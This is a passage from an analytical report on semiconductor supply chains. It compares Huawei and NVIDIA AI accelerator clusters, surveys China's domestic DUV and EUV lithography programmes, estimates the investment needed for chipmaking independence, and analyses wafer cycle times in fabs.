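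The comparison below uses Epoch AI's prices of about $40,000 for a B300 and $20,000 for an Ascend, though the Ascend price is only an assumption. It also assumes that a B300 draws 1,400 W and an Ascend 600 W. For yields, it assumes that 45% of NVIDIA's 800 mm² dies work and that 70% of SMIC's phone chips do, which implies 36% for Ascend dies.

| | 100,000 B300s | 675,000 Ascend 950s |
|---|---|---|
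| Price of the accelerators | $4 billion | $13.5 billion |
| Power for the accelerators | 140 MW | 405 MW |
| Processor wafers | About 7,000 | About 26,000 |
| High-bandwidth memory | 29 million GB | 65 million GB |
| Total memory bandwidth | 0.8 million TB/s | 2.7 million TB/s |

Electricity is a small part of the extra cost. At $70 per megawatt-hour, the additional 265 MW costs about $160 million a year, compared with $9.5 billion more for the accelerators. The extra buildings and cooling would add to the cost. The 26,000 processor wafers needed over a year, about 2,200 a month, are not an obstacle either, although a 30% yield on phone chips would raise the yearly total to nearly 300,000.

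Memory is the tighter limit. Even with the 96 GB version of the Ascend, the larger cluster needs more than twice as much HBM. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will make only 320,000 of its HBM-equipped Ascend 950s in 2026, a quarter of them with smuggled memory. The cluster would take two years of output at that rate.

How the two chips compare depends on the task. When a trained model generates text, memory bandwidth often sets the speed, and 200,000 Ascends match 100,000 B300s at about the same price. Training is harder, because hundreds of thousands of chips have to exchange data constantly. Huawei plans to join 8,192 chips in one system, but distant chips in it share slower links. If the larger cluster kept its chips only two-thirds as busy, it would need about a million of them. Huawei's software is also less mature. The Chinese developer DeepSeek tried to train a model on Ascends but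 returned to NVIDIA, even though Huawei's engineers helped.

A single wealthy project could therefore make up for weaker chips by using more of them, at roughly three times the price, provided it could buy the memory. Competing with the whole industry this way is much harder. Epoch AI estimates Huawei's 2026 output of computing power at less than 4% of NVIDIA's, and expects NVIDIA's advantage per chip to grow from about 7 times to 17.5 times within a year.

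## How far has China got in replacing foreign lithography?

Export controls stop China from buying EUV scanners and limit its purchases of the better DUV machines, so it is trying to build both. Its programme is the best evidence of how long a determined actor needs to reach the third degree of independence, making its own tools. By late 2026 Chinese companies were building simple DUV scanners in series and had begun to build immersion scanners, the most advanced DUV type, which put water between the lens and the wafer. In December 2025 Reuters reported that a Chinese EUV prototype was producing light but had not made a working chip.

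### From dry scanners to immersion scanners

Shanghai Micro Electronics Equipment (SMEE), founded in 2002, says it is the only Chinese company that delivers dry scanners in series. Dry scanners have air between the lens and the wafer. SMEE's machines use 365 or 248 nm light. With 248 nm light, an NA of 0.8 and a k of 0.28, the finest pitch is about 174 nm, more than twice the 80 nm of an immersion scanner.

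SMEE claims that its scanners have helped produce more than ten million wafers and are in operation over 92% of the time, according to *China's SMEE displays next-generation dry lithography platform at CIIE*, an article in the state-run Global Times. If SMEE counts every exposure, one modern scanner exposing 200 wafers an hour would reach ten million in about six years. SMEE has real production experience, but on a small scale.

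SMEE took much longer than it had hoped to develop an immersion scanner. In 2020 Chinese media reported that the company would deliver its first one by the end of 2021. It had not done so by December 2022, when the United States restricted sales of American technology to it.

Production finally began in 2026 at a different company, Shanghai Aishengna Electronic Technology, according to Potkin's July Reuters report, *China starts production of home-grown immersion DUV chipmaking tools*. Aishengna is a state-owned company established in August 2023, and it took over teams from SMEE and from Yuliangsheng, a Shanghai start-up. bin.ua's *Конкурент ASML* reports that SMIC had been testing Yuliangsheng's immersion scanner since September 2025.

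Aishengna planned to build about five machines in 2026 and 20 in 2027. DIGITIMES's *China's 28nm DUV lithography enters fab validation* (2026) reports that it had delivered the first five by the end of July, so that chipmakers could begin testing them for 28 nm chips. TecnoAndroid's *Huawei sfida ASML* gives a target of 12 machines for 2026, but most other reports give five. ASML plans to ship about 130 immersion scanners in 2026 (James, *Chinese chipmaking tool roadmaps examined*, 2026) and to raise its capacity by 30% in 2027, so Aishengna's 20 machines would be about 12% of ASML's output that year.

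Even 25 mediocre machines could matter to China. If each exposed 100 wafers an hour and ran half the time, well below ASML's standard, it would make 36,000 exposures a month. ASML estimates that a wafer of 7 nm chips needs 34 DUV exposure steps, so each machine could support about 1,050 wafers a month, and all 25 about 26,000. That is several times what Huawei's AI accelerators would need if SMIC's yields were good.

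It is less clear whether the machines can align layers well enough for double or quadruple patterning. JP Morgan's analysts cautioned that making a handful of immersion scanners is different from making ones that maintain yield, overlay and speed over thousands of wafers. Reuters' source said the Aishengna machine needed more testing and was far from matching ASML's. James (2026), in *Shanghai Aishengna named as the maker of China's first domestic immersion DUV*, does not expect a viable domestic scanner for 7 nm chips until 2038.

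### Foreign parts inside the domestic machine

Huawei coordinates much of this work. *China's answer to ASML runs on German lenses* (Stanciuc, 2026) relays a Financial Times report that Huawei is investing in lithography suppliers and helping them get their machines into fabs, including SMIC's. Lin Qingyuan, an analyst at the investment research firm Bernstein, compared Huawei's role to that of a project manager. A prototype is of little use until thousands of suppliers and customers improve it together, and no Chinese company previously had the money and influence to organise them.

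Yuliangsheng grew out of SiCarrier, an equipment maker with close ties to Huawei, although Huawei denies any affiliation. Its scanner uses projection lenses from Zeiss, which says it sells lithography optics only to ASML. According to 聯合新聞網's *陸製自製DUV首度進自家產線測試 華為扮演統籌者角色*, people in the industry think Yuliangsheng may have bought the lenses second-hand in China. Second-hand lenses could equip a few prototypes, but there would hardly be enough of them for 20 machines a year.

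Huawei's investment arm has therefore put money into a Fujian company that is developing projection lenses and into Beijing RSLaser, which is working with SMEE on a laser for a 28 nm scanner. RSLaser's lasers would replace those from Cymer and Gigaphoton. Some critical parts of Aishengna's machines still come from Japan, and bin.ua reports that delays at Chinese suppliers are holding back output. Making the chips also requires photoresist, and Chinese companies have less than 1% of the market for the immersion type.

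Chinese chipmakers are protecting themselves in case domestic lithography tools fail. SMIC still relies mainly on ASML's scanners for volume production, and the memory makers CXMT and YMTC have reportedly stockpiled enough ASML machines for three years of expansion. The stockpiles let their fabs keep growing while engineers test domestic tools, but they also reduce the pressure to adopt those tools.

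Lin Qingyuan thinks tighter export controls could speed up the domestic programme. A fab that can buy from ASML has little reason to risk its yield on an experimental Chinese scanner, so the domestic toolmaker gets no data from real production. If the controls leave the fab no alternative, the toolmaker gains a customer and the production data it needs.

### The Shenzhen prototype

The EUV programme is separate and far more secret. *How China built its 'Manhattan Project' to rival the West*, a Reuters investigation by Potkin from December 2025, describes a prototype in a high-security laboratory in Shenzhen. Two people with knowledge of the project told Reuters that a team of former ASML engineers had finished it in early 2025 by reverse-engineering ASML's machines. The team was testing the prototype, which generated EUV light but had not yet produced working chips.

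The prototype fills almost a whole factory floor, while ASML's scanner is about the size of a school bus. The engineers tried and failed to match ASML's size, then built a much larger machine to get more power. They salvaged parts from older ASML machines and bought others from ASML's suppliers through second-hand markets, sometimes using intermediaries to hide the final buyer. The machine also contains restricted components from Nikon and Canon. ASML told Reuters that it had never sold an EUV system to a customer in China, so any genuine EUV parts must have come from outside the country.

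Optics are the main weakness. The sources said researchers had struggled to obtain mirrors comparable to Zeiss's. A state institute in Changchun got the EUV light into the prototype's optical system, which made the machine operational, but the optics still needed a lot of refinement. A stronger light source could compensate for mirrors that reflect too little light, but not for badly shaped mirrors that blur the image.

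Reuters' sources thought that reverse-engineering the machines would have been nearly impossible without the former ASML staff. Many of these staff were recently retired engineers born in China. One recruit received an identity card with a false name and found former colleagues working under aliases. In 2019 China began a recruitment drive that offered foreign-based chip experts signing bonuses of 3 million to 5 million yuan ($420,000 to $700,000), plus help with buying a home.

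ASML has few ways to stop this. European privacy law limits how far it can track former employees, and non-disclosure agreements are hard to enforce abroad. In 2019, ASML won an $845 million judgment against a former engineer accused of stealing trade secrets. He filed for bankruptcy and kept working in Beijing with Chinese government support, according to court documents.

About 100 recent graduates take apart and reassemble components from EUV and DUV scanners. A camera films each desk, and workers who reassemble a part successfully receive a bonus. The government runs the project, and Huawei coordinates companies and state institutes with thousands of engineers between them. Staff in Huawei's chip teams often sleep at work during the week, and the company isolates the teams from each other. This isolation protects secrets but must also make it harder for a team to learn that another has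 changed a part its own design depends on.

The account relies on unnamed people, as the Global Times pointed out in a reply to Reuters. Asia Times notes that the Global Times did not deny that the laboratory existed. In March 2025 Chinese media had also reported that Huawei was testing an EUV machine in Dongguan, next to Shenzhen, with optics from Changchun and a light source from Harbin Institute of Technology, integrated by SMEE. The reports make it likely that a prototype exists, but nobody outside the project knows how much light reaches its wafers or how sharp the image is.

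### Working chips by 2028 or 2030

The government wants the prototype to make working chips by 2028, but people close to the project told Reuters that 2030 was more realistic. A few working test chips would meet either target. Producing chips for sale at a reasonable yield would take much longer.

ASML had a working prototype in 2001, researchers made full-field test chips on its machines in 2008, and the first products followed in 2019. At the same pace from early 2025, China would have test chips in 2032 and products in about 2043. Working chips in 2030 would mean reaching the test-chip stage in five years instead of seven. If China then took half as long as ASML to get from test chips to products, commercial production would start in about 2035 or 2036.

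China has reason to expect faster progress than ASML made, because it knows which design works, has people who built that design, and need not wait for chipmakers to decide they want EUV. heise online's *China is said to have a functioning EUV lithography system* still predicts that series production will take several more years, and that High-NA machines will probably be established elsewhere by then. The Shenzhen team also has to replace its machine's salvaged parts before anyone can build the machine in quantity.

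### Langdao Silex's 15 watts

A more open Chinese effort appeared in October 2026, when Langdao Silex showed a prototype EUV light source at an industrial fair in Shanghai but did not switch it on. Former members of a Tsinghua University plasma laboratory founded the company in 2024. It claims more than 15 W of EUV light, over 100 hours of continuous operation and 90% domestic components. Tom's Hardware points out that nobody has verified the running time and that the 90% could refer to the number of parts or their value.

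Langdao has not said where it measured the 15 W, but its specifications suggest it was at the plasma, whereas ASML measures its power at the intermediate focus. Langdao's laser delivers 1,000 W and the company gives a conversion efficiency of just over 2%, which makes about 20 W at the plasma before any losses.

The losses given earlier for Cymer's collector and hydrogen allow a rough conversion. They would leave

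15 W × 0.80 × 0.50 × 0.75 = 4.5 W

at the intermediate focus. A 30% reserve for dose control would reduce that to about 3 W. With the same mirrors and resist as in the earlier formula, a scanner with 3 to 4.5 W would print about three or four wafers an hour.

ASML's machines delivered about 10 W at this measurement point in 2007, 11 W while exposing wafers in 2012, 250 W in 2018 and 600 W in 2026. Langdao's 15 W, converted to the same measure, is below all of these figures, and ASML's 250 W sources of 2018 were 55 to 80 times as powerful. Without the conversion, Langdao would look close to ASML's position between 2007 and 2012, and the 2018 sources would seem only 17 times as powerful.

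Cymer's timeline is also a poor guide to Langdao's. Cymer's 11 W source already worked inside a scanner that exposed wafers at a customer's site, and Cymer was building others. Langdao has a laboratory source and has not shown a collection system. But Cymer had to work out how to hit each tin droplet with two laser pulses and how to protect the collector, while Langdao can read how that works.

The 100 hours Langdao claims is too short to show much about its source's lifetime. At its highest rate of 20,000 pulses a second, the source would fire 7.2 billion times in that period. By 2012, Cymer's improved collector had lasted through 28 billion pulses without measurable loss, in a test where far more powerful explosions produced the debris. Langdao also reports that its source's output varies by 5%. ASML's sources must keep the dose error in each exposure below 0.5%, although averaging over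 many pulses helps.

Langdao expects to need three to five years to bring its EUV light source to market, which means 2029 to 2031. Li (2026), in *China's 90%-localized EUV light source debuts at 15W*, names output power and long-term stability as the main obstacles. Tom's Hardware expects the source to be useful only in development tools during that time, since ASML and Cymer needed about six years to go from 11 W to 125–150 W. Developing photoresists and inspecting masks need much less EUV light than a scanner does, so Langdao could sell a product for those uses long before it could equip a fab.

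### Other Chinese light sources

Several other Chinese groups are working on the source, and they have chosen different methods.

| Group | Method | Published result |
|---|---|---|
| Langdao Silex | Laser on tin droplets | 15 W, probably at the plasma |
| EUVIC Optics | Solid-state laser on tin droplets | Engineering prototype; no power figure |
| Lin Nan's team in Shanghai | Solid-state laser on tin | 3.42% of laser energy converted to EUV light |
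| Harbin Institute of Technology | Laser plus electric discharge | About 100 W, according to Chinese media |

Lin Nan worked at ASML from 2015 until April 2021, when he moved to a state optics institute in Shanghai. Reuters calls him ASML's former head of light source technology and reports that his team filed eight EUV patents in 18 months. Asia Times found no public evidence that he belongs to the Shenzhen project. His team's result is slightly above the 3.2% a Dutch research centre reached in a comparable experiment in 2019, but below the 5.5% the team regards as the commercial standard. It comes from a laboratory experiment with individual pulses rather than a source that runs for weeks.

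The solid-state laser suits China, which already uses such lasers widely in industry. It also avoids patents on the carbon dioxide lasers that ASML uses. EUVIC Optics also chose a solid-state laser. iXBT, a Russian technology site, reports that EUVIC also replaces the single large collector with an array of small mirrors and feeds the tin through wider nozzles to reduce clogging. It uses hydrogen and a film of carbon nanotubes to protect the mirrors. EUVIC's founder says the source is ready for chip inspection and resist development.

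Harbin's 100 W would be the highest Chinese figure, but the reports do not establish where it was measured. Its discharge method is also hard to scale up, which is why ASML abandoned a discharge source in favour of a laser. Harbin's source might produce useful light sooner than a laser source but never reach the power a busy fab needs.

### The money behind the programme

Beijing's main instrument is a national chip fund, usually called the Big Fund. It raised about 139 billion yuan in its first phase in 2014, 204 billion in its second in 2019 and 344 billion in its third in 2024, for a total of 687 billion yuan (about $100 billion at the July 2026 exchange rate). Two companies owned by the Shanghai authorities put in a further 7 billion yuan ($1.0 billion) as Aishengna's registered capital.

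This total is a poor measure of spending on lithography. The Big Fund invests across the whole chip industry, and much of its money has gone to fabs. Registered capital is also a commitment that the owners may pay over several years. But the total leaves out provincial and city funds, research grants, tax relief and Huawei's own spending. The Reuters account gives no budget for the Shenzhen project.

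Asia Times reports that Huawei and SiCarrier coordinated more than 3,000 researchers on lithography, deposition and etching. If each researcher cost $100,000 a year including equipment and overheads, a round number for illustration, 3,000 of them would cost $1.8 billion over six years. Even if the true figure were several times higher, China could pay it. The Big Fund has raised seven to eleven times the $9 billion to $14 billion that EUV development appears to have cost in the West.

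Private investment is small by comparison. EUVIC raised about 50 million yuan ($7 million), mostly from Singapore's Vertex Ventures. That is about 3% of the price of one ASML EUV scanner, which Reuters put at roughly $250 million in December 2025. China is short of precision optics, reliable suppliers and hours of running machines, and none of these grows in proportion to spending.

### Forecasts of a Chinese machine

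Forecasts differ partly because they concern different milestones. The Chinese government's date is for working chips, while most outside experts' forecasts are for machines that a fab could use profitably.

| Who | Milestone | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese government, according to Reuters' sources | Working chips from the Shenzhen prototype | 2028 |
| People close to that project | Working chips from the Shenzhen prototype | 2030 |
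| Langdao Silex | Its light source on the market | 2029–2031 |
| AI Futures Project, an AI forecasting group | Commercial Chinese immersion DUV | Mid-2030s |
| Korean experts | A viable Chinese EUV machine | After 2036 |
| James | A viable domestic DUV scanner for 7 nm chips | 2038 |

*China talks up EUV progress, but gap with ASML remains wide* (Jo, 2026) reports the views of two South Korean academics. Ahn Jin-ho, an EUV specialist at Hanyang University, thinks China may publicise prototypes to persuade the United States and its allies that export controls are pointless. Kim Hyung-joon of Seoul National University says that state-funded projects need to show results and attract more money. Ahn also says that China announced a DUV scanner some years ago, but that he has not heard of any fab using it in mass production.

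These motives are a good reason to discount public announcements such as Langdao's. They give less reason to doubt the Shenzhen project, which China kept secret and Reuters discovered. But the experts' technical argument applies to both. Korea JoongAng Daily's *China develops domestic DUV lithography, but likelihood of EUV advance remains wafer-thin* explains that DUV experience does not lead directly to EUV, because EUV needs a different light source and optics. Ahn argues there that ASML's main advantage is the feedback it gets from suppliers and leading customers, which copying a machine does not provide.

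Other experts are more optimistic. An analyst cited by Reuters thought it was technically feasible for China to build an EUV machine, since commercial ones already exist, and that the only question was when. Reuters also noted that analysts had expected China to need a decade to match the West, and that a working prototype could put it years ahead of that forecast. ASML's chief executive had said in April 2025 that China would need "many, many years".

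The AI Futures Project made its forecast in June 2026, a month before the news that Aishengna had started production. That news should bring the date forward somewhat, but chipmakers can take many months to qualify each new machine. If even immersion DUV reaches commercial use only in the early 2030s, a competitive EUV scanner before 2035 looks unlikely. The earlier estimate of 12 to 18 years for a follower gives a similar date, 2031 to 2037, if the effort began in 2019. That estimate assumes open access to experienced suppliers, which China lacks, so the later half of the range is more plausible for volume production.

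### What China still had access to

An actor without foreign machines or staff would probably take longer than China. Engineers in Shenzhen could take apart ASML parts and had colleagues who knew why ASML had designed them that way. Chinese fabs could also keep making chips on about 1,400 ASML DUV scanners while domestic toolmakers learned, and China still accounted for roughly 16% of ASML's sales in the first half of 2026. A fully isolated actor would have to build its own scanners before it had a fab to test its other tools in.

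China also had advantages that a rich company would struggle to get. It could direct state institutes, fund work for decades and get domestic chipmakers to try unproven machines. Its courts gave ASML little protection against former employees. An AI company would have to persuade suppliers and chipmakers to cooperate, and ASML could sue it.

But a company in the United States or an allied country could hire experienced engineers openly, buy deposition and measurement tools, and order most components without smuggling them. China's record would overstate the time such a company needed if only ASML refused to deal with it, but would be closer to a minimum if every foreign supplier refused.

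The MATCH Act, a bill introduced in the US Congress in April 2026, would bar maintenance and spare parts for the ASML scanners already in China. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it that month. heise online notes that ASML's own engineers normally set up and service its machines, so even a large stockpile of scanners could become much less useful if they stopped coming.

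## How much money is already embodied in the supply chain?

Over the 20 years to 2025, chipmakers and their suppliers spent roughly $2.4 trillion to $2.7 trillion on the plants, machines and research behind the world's chips. Perhaps $1.0 trillion to $1.2 trillion of that remains after depreciation. An independent project would not need to match either sum, because it would supply one customer instead of the whole world. A project with one large logic fab and the memory to go with it would cost about $50 billion to $70 billion for the first degree of independence and perhaps $225 billion to $580 billion for the fourth.

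### Twenty years of fabs and research

The most detailed breakdown of the industry's spending is for 2019. *Strengthening the Global Semiconductor Supply Chain in an Uncertain Era* (Varas, Varadarajan and colleagues, 2021), a study by Boston Consulting Group (BCG) and the Semiconductor Industry Association (SIA), which represents American chip companies, estimates that the industry spent $108 billion on capital and $92 billion on research that year. More than half of the research spending went into designing chips, which several AI developers already do. The study's percentages imply the following amounts for everything except design.

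| Activity | Capital spending, 2019 | Research, 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| Making chips on wafers | $69 billion | $12 billion |
| Packaging and testing | $14 billion | $3 billion |
| Machines | $3 billion | $8 billion |
| Materials | $7 billion | $1 billion |
| Design software and reusable designs | Under $1 billion | $3 billion |
| Total | $93 billion | $27 billion |

Another $17 billion or so went into basic research at companies, universities and public laboratories. Only some of it concerned manufacturing, so research on production came to between $27 billion and $43 billion.

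Extending these figures to other years takes some assumptions. Equipment sales grew from $64 billion in 2019 to $135.1 billion in 2025, the total that SEMI (2026) reported in April. That is about 13% a year. Suppose that capital spending grew at the same rate after 2019 and at 5% a year before, and that research grew at 10% and 5%. Suppose also that plants, machines and knowledge all lose 15% of their value each year, so that a machine keeps 44% of its value after five years. The value left in 2025 is then

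K = Σ I_t × 0.85^(2025 − t)

where I_t is the spending in year t.

| | Spent 2016–2025 | Spent 2006–2025 | Value left in 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plants and machines | $1,230 billion | $1,850 billion | $820 billion |
| Research | $330–530 billion | $500–820 billion | $210–350 billion |
| Total | $1,560–1,760 billion | $2,350–2,670 billion | $1,030–1,170 billion |

The assumptions behind the first row also imply that companies invested about $690 billion in wafer fabs from 2013 to 2022. This is close to the independent figure of $720 billion in *Emerging Resilience in the Semiconductor Supply Chain* (Varadarajan, Koch-Weser and colleagues, 2024).

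The research row has weaker support. The only other published total is in *GATE* (2025), an economic model of AI automation by Epoch AI, which uses $100 billion a year for all hardware research, including chip design. *GATE* takes Intel's $17.5 billion as the largest budget and assumes that the second-largest firm spends half that amount, the third-largest a third of it, and so on down to the hundredth. It allows for a tenfold error in either direction.

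The totals also count some money twice, because the price of a machine covers part of the cost of its research. That overlap is at most about $100 billion over ten years. The larger problem is that the totals include every kind of chip, even those for cars and power supplies. Logic and DRAM make up 81% of the wafer fab equipment spending that SEMI (2026) forecast in July for this year, and part of the logic share is for older processes.

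### The 2021 estimate of regional self-sufficiency

Varas and colleagues also estimated the cost of splitting the global supply chain into separate regional ones. In their scenario, the United States, Europe, China and the rest of Asia each built a complete chain, from design software to packaging, large enough to meet its own demand in 2019. Counting only what each region lacked, they estimated a combined cost of $900 billion to $1,225 billion.

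Fabs and packaging plants make up $755 billion to $785 billion of this. The regions would have to add capacity equal to 40% of the world's existing capacity. Chip design, design software and machines add $130 billion to $400 billion, which would pay for 5 to 15 years of research before the new local firms had anything to sell. Materials add $15 billion to $40 billion. The low end of each range assumes one local company per activity, and the high end assumes three, the usual number in today's market.

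The regional chains would also cost $45–125 billion more to run each year, mainly because the new firms would repeat one another's research. Varas and colleagues calculated that passing all the costs on to customers would raise chip prices by 35–65%. Chip sales were $412 billion in 2019, so that increase implies recovering the upfront cost over about nine years.

Their figure for fabs fits the estimate above. If 40% of the world's capacity costs about $770 billion, all of it would cost about $1.9 trillion, close to the $1.85 trillion the industry spent on plants and machines over 20 years.

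The study does not account for companies that try and fail, growth in demand after 2019, or whether a region could do the work at all, so its estimate is too low. But the SIA was arguing for open trade and a limited programme of subsidies, so it had a reason to present self-sufficiency as expensive.

China provides a partial test of these estimates. Varas and colleagues estimated that it would need $175 billion to $250 billion to build a self-sufficient chip supply chain. By 2024 its public chip funds had reached $142 billion, according to Varadarajan and colleagues, and private companies had invested as well. Chinese fabs still rely mainly on ASML's scanners for volume production.

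### What has changed since 2021

BCG's *Emerging Resilience in the Semiconductor Supply Chain* (2024), a briefing accompanying the newer study, still used the 2021 totals, but the industry has grown a lot since 2021. SEMI (2025) put the chip market at nearly $630 billion last October. If the cost of self-sufficiency had risen in proportion to sales, it would now be $1.4 trillion to $1.9 trillion. That probably overstates the increase, because part of the growth in sales came from higher prices for AI chips.

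Fabs have also become more expensive. Varas and colleagues put the cost of a standard-size advanced logic or memory fab at about $20 billion, while a 2 nm logic fab now costs $25 billion to $35 billion.

Production has also begun to spread. In 2019 Taiwan had 92% of the world's capacity below 10 nm and South Korea had the rest. TSMC and Intel now both make leading-edge chips in the United States. Varadarajan and colleagues list incentives worth about $317 billion from six governments, not counting a 25% American tax credit. They expected companies to invest $2.3 trillion in wafer fabs from 2024 to 2032, 28% of it in the United States. They thought that share would have been 9% without the American subsidies.

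They expected much less change in machines and design software, where a few specialised vendors dominate and have less need to be near the fabs. The first degree of independence is therefore spreading to more countries, but the third is still as rare as it was in 2019.

### Why past spending and machine prices both mislead

A newcomer would not have to repeat all of the industry's spending. Much of it paid for capacity to serve other customers, and some paid for dead ends such as X-ray lithography. A project to make 2 nm chips also doesn't need to build a 90 nm fab first.

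In other ways a newcomer would pay more. The established companies financed much of their learning by selling chips, as CXMT did with ordinary memory. An AI project that made only accelerators would have to scrap many of its early wafers and pay for them itself.

The price of the machines is also a poor guide. Rebuilding the 48 advanced logic fabs that the OECD counted would cost $1.9 trillion to $2.7 trillion at today's 2 nm prices, at least as much as the whole industry spent on plants and machines in 20 years. This far overstates the cost of replacing them, because most of those fabs run older, cheaper processes.

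A single project usually costs more than the price of its machines. Varas and colleagues estimated that an advanced logic or memory fab costs $30 billion to $40 billion to build and run for ten years, so the initial $20 billion is only half to two-thirds of the total. A fab also needs 3,000 to 6,000 staff, most of them skilled technicians whom the owner has to recruit and train.

Some of what a fab needs is not for sale. For example, no maker of competitive HBM has offered a licence. A project can hire engineers one at a time, but the knowledge of why a process works is spread across large teams. A rich company might try to buy a whole supplier, but the governments that restrict exports of ASML's machines would probably block the sale.

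Varas and colleagues estimated that replacing Taiwan's foundries elsewhere would take at least three years and $350 billion. That money would buy the capacity, but someone would still have to supply TSMC's process technology.

### A cost range for each degree

The ranges below are for a project with 20,000 logic wafer starts a month. At the earlier figure of 14 Rubin-sized accelerators per wafer, it would make about 3.4 million accelerators a year and need about 76,000 DRAM wafers a month.

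| Degree of independence | What the project adds | Added cost | Total so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own fab | Logic fab, memory fab and packaging plant | $50–70 billion | $50–70 billion |
| Own process | 5 to 10 years of process research | $27–55 billion | $77–125 billion |
| Own tools | Research on machines and design software | $70–210 billion | $145–335 billion |
| Own parts and materials | Research on parts, and materials plants | $80–250 billion | $225–580 billion |

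The first row assumes $25 billion to $35 billion for the logic fab, $20 billion to $30 billion for memory and $5 billion for packaging. It also assumes that a memory company would agree to license its process.

For process research, the range uses TSMC's 2022 spending, which *GATE* gives as $5.47 billion. That budget covers several process generations at once, so it leaves some room for a memory process.

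The low figure for tools is half of what toolmakers and design software companies spent on research from 2016 to 2025, under the growth assumptions above. The high figure is all of their research spending from 2006 to 2025. EUV lithography alone appears to have cost $9 billion to $14 billion to develop, so even the low figure would also cover several other machines that are difficult to develop.

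The last row is closer to a guess, because nobody has published a research total for parts makers. Suppliers make most of an EUV scanner, so the range assumes that the parts need as much research as the machines. The figure for materials plants comes from the 2021 study.

All four rows assume that each effort succeeds the first time. If the project instead paid three rival teams to develop every tool and part, the total for the fourth degree would rise to $0.5 trillion to $1.4 trillion. The ranges also leave out running costs, which are $1 billion to $2 billion a year for each fab, according to figures from Varas and colleagues.

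### When money stops being the limit

The largest technology companies could pay these sums. Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta planned to invest about $725 billion in 2026, mostly in data centres and the chips inside them, according to Financial Times figures reported in Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, Meta, and Amazon capex spending to hit $725 billion in 2026*. At that rate, they would spend as much in under four years as the chip industry spent on production in 20 years.

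The fourth degree of independence would cost $23 billion to $58 billion a year over ten years. That is 3–8% of the four companies' combined planned spending, or 12–32% of the average company's. With three teams for every tool and part, it would cost $50 billion to $141 billion a year. The average company could afford the low end, but the high end would take more than three-quarters of its budget.

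For the first degree, money stops being the limit early. A project that can spend $25 billion to $35 billion a year for two years can pay for the fabs in the example, but then has to wait for construction and tools. If equipment makes up 77% of the cost, as it did for the industry in 2019, the project would need $39 billion to $54 billion of it. If it bought this over two years, each year's purchases would equal 12–16% of the $165.9 billion in equipment sales that SEMI forecast for 2026, a share that an early buyer could plausibly get.

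A project to replace a large part of the world's capacity would soon run out of machines to buy. Forecast worldwide equipment sales for 2026 are less than a quarter of the four companies' budgets. Toolmakers do respond to demand, since the July forecast was 14% higher than the $145 billion that SEMI (2025) predicted in December. But SEMI expects sales to grow by only about 18% a year after 2026, to $229.5 billion in 2028.

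A buyer in a hurry could bid for priority. *GATE* includes a formula for how much faster expansion raises costs. With its default settings, the cost of each unit of computing capacity rises by a factor of

((1 + 2g)⁴ − 1) / 8g

where g is the new capacity added in a year as a share of the existing stock. Adding 10% makes each unit 1.3 times as expensive, and adding 25% makes it twice as expensive. Adding 100% makes it ten times as expensive. The settings are assumptions and look too steep for AI chips, because spending on their components more than doubled in 2025 without anything like a tenfold rise in prices. But they reflect a real problem, since suppliers need time to build their own factories.

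Research also becomes less productive per dollar as budgets grow. *GATE* assumes that doubling spending on hardware research speeds up progress by only 10%, and that spending ten times as much speeds it up by 38%. It bases this loosely on data from a chess program. The assumption describes research at the frontier, and someone copying a known design might gain more from extra teams.

For the third and fourth degrees, money probably stops being the main limit somewhere between $50 billion and $140 billion a year, which would pay for the fabs and for three teams working on every tool and part. More money could pay for a fourth team, but that team would also need mirrors that take a year to make and a working machine to test them in.

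## Which waiting times in chip development are physical?

Money can't shorten steps that take a fixed time, such as a stress test, but much of the waiting in chip development has other causes. Wafers spend most of their months in a fab in queues. Roughly a third of their time there is physically necessary, and spare capacity could remove most of the rest. Spare machines and good management could also remove much of the time engineers spend waiting for masks, shared production runs and decisions.

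### Why a wafer takes four months

A wafer's cycle time is the time from entering the fab to leaving it finished. In February 2021 the SIA put it at about 12 weeks on average and 14 to 20 weeks for advanced processes, according to an article on the engineering site EmbeddedRelated. Wang (2026), in *Between Spark and Silicon*, warns against reading these older figures as a measurement of today's fabs. According to van Gerven (2025), in *Rapidus bets on ultra-fast cycle time at 2nm*, Rapidus told a conference in 2025 that a 2 nm wafer typically takes 120 days, or about 17 weeks, which is still within the 2021 range for advanced processes.

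Fabs compare their speed in days per mask layer, because each layer goes through roughly the same steps. Semiconductor Engineering's *Battling Fab Cycle Times* gave an average of 1 to 1.5 days in 2017. EmbeddedRelated compared several other estimates and settled on 1 to 2 days.

Current schedules fit that range. The table combines the dates of TSMC's shared runs with the layer counts that EmbeddedRelated quotes. The dates come from *TSMC Run Schedule 2026* (2025), published by Europractice, a service that gets universities and small companies onto commercial production lines.

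| Process | Mask layers | Finished design to shipped chips | Days per layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 28 nm | 40–50 | 82 days | 1.6–2.1 |
| 16 nm | About 60 | 88 days | 1.5 |
| 7 nm | 80–85 | 121 days | 1.4–1.5 |

These times include making the first masks and cutting up the finished wafers, so making the wafers alone takes somewhat less time. Cycle times have grown with each node even though the machines have become faster. Robert Leachman, who studies chip production at the University of California, Berkeley, told Semiconductor Engineering that process complexity had grown faster than machine productivity.

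Only part of the 120 days is work on the wafer. FabTime (2007), a newsletter from a maker of fab software, defines the X-factor as cycle time divided by pure processing time. At 3X, wafers spend two hours waiting or moving for every hour on a machine. jms_embedded, a contributor to the SemiWiki forum, estimated 5 to 16 hours of processing per layer from X-factors of 3 to 5 and a cycle time of 1 to 2 days per layer. For a chip with 80 layers, that is 17 to 53 days of processing.

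Transport is a small part of the production cycle. Automated vehicles on overhead rails carry wafers between machines in sealed pods. If a wafer makes 1,000 trips of ten minutes each, it spends about seven days in transit. If the full cycle takes three times as long as the processing alone (3X), a 120-day cycle would consist of about 40 days of processing, 7 of transport and 73 of queueing.

### How spare machines and priority shorten the queue

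Wafers queue in a fab for several reasons. A fab has 60 to 80 types of equipment, and wafers return to the same machines again and again, according to EmbeddedRelated. Some furnaces wait until they have several lots (groups of 25 wafers that travel together) to process at once. Machines also break down, and they need new settings when the product changes.

A standard approximation for a single machine shows how waiting grows as the machine gets busier:

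X = 1 + V × u / (1 − u)

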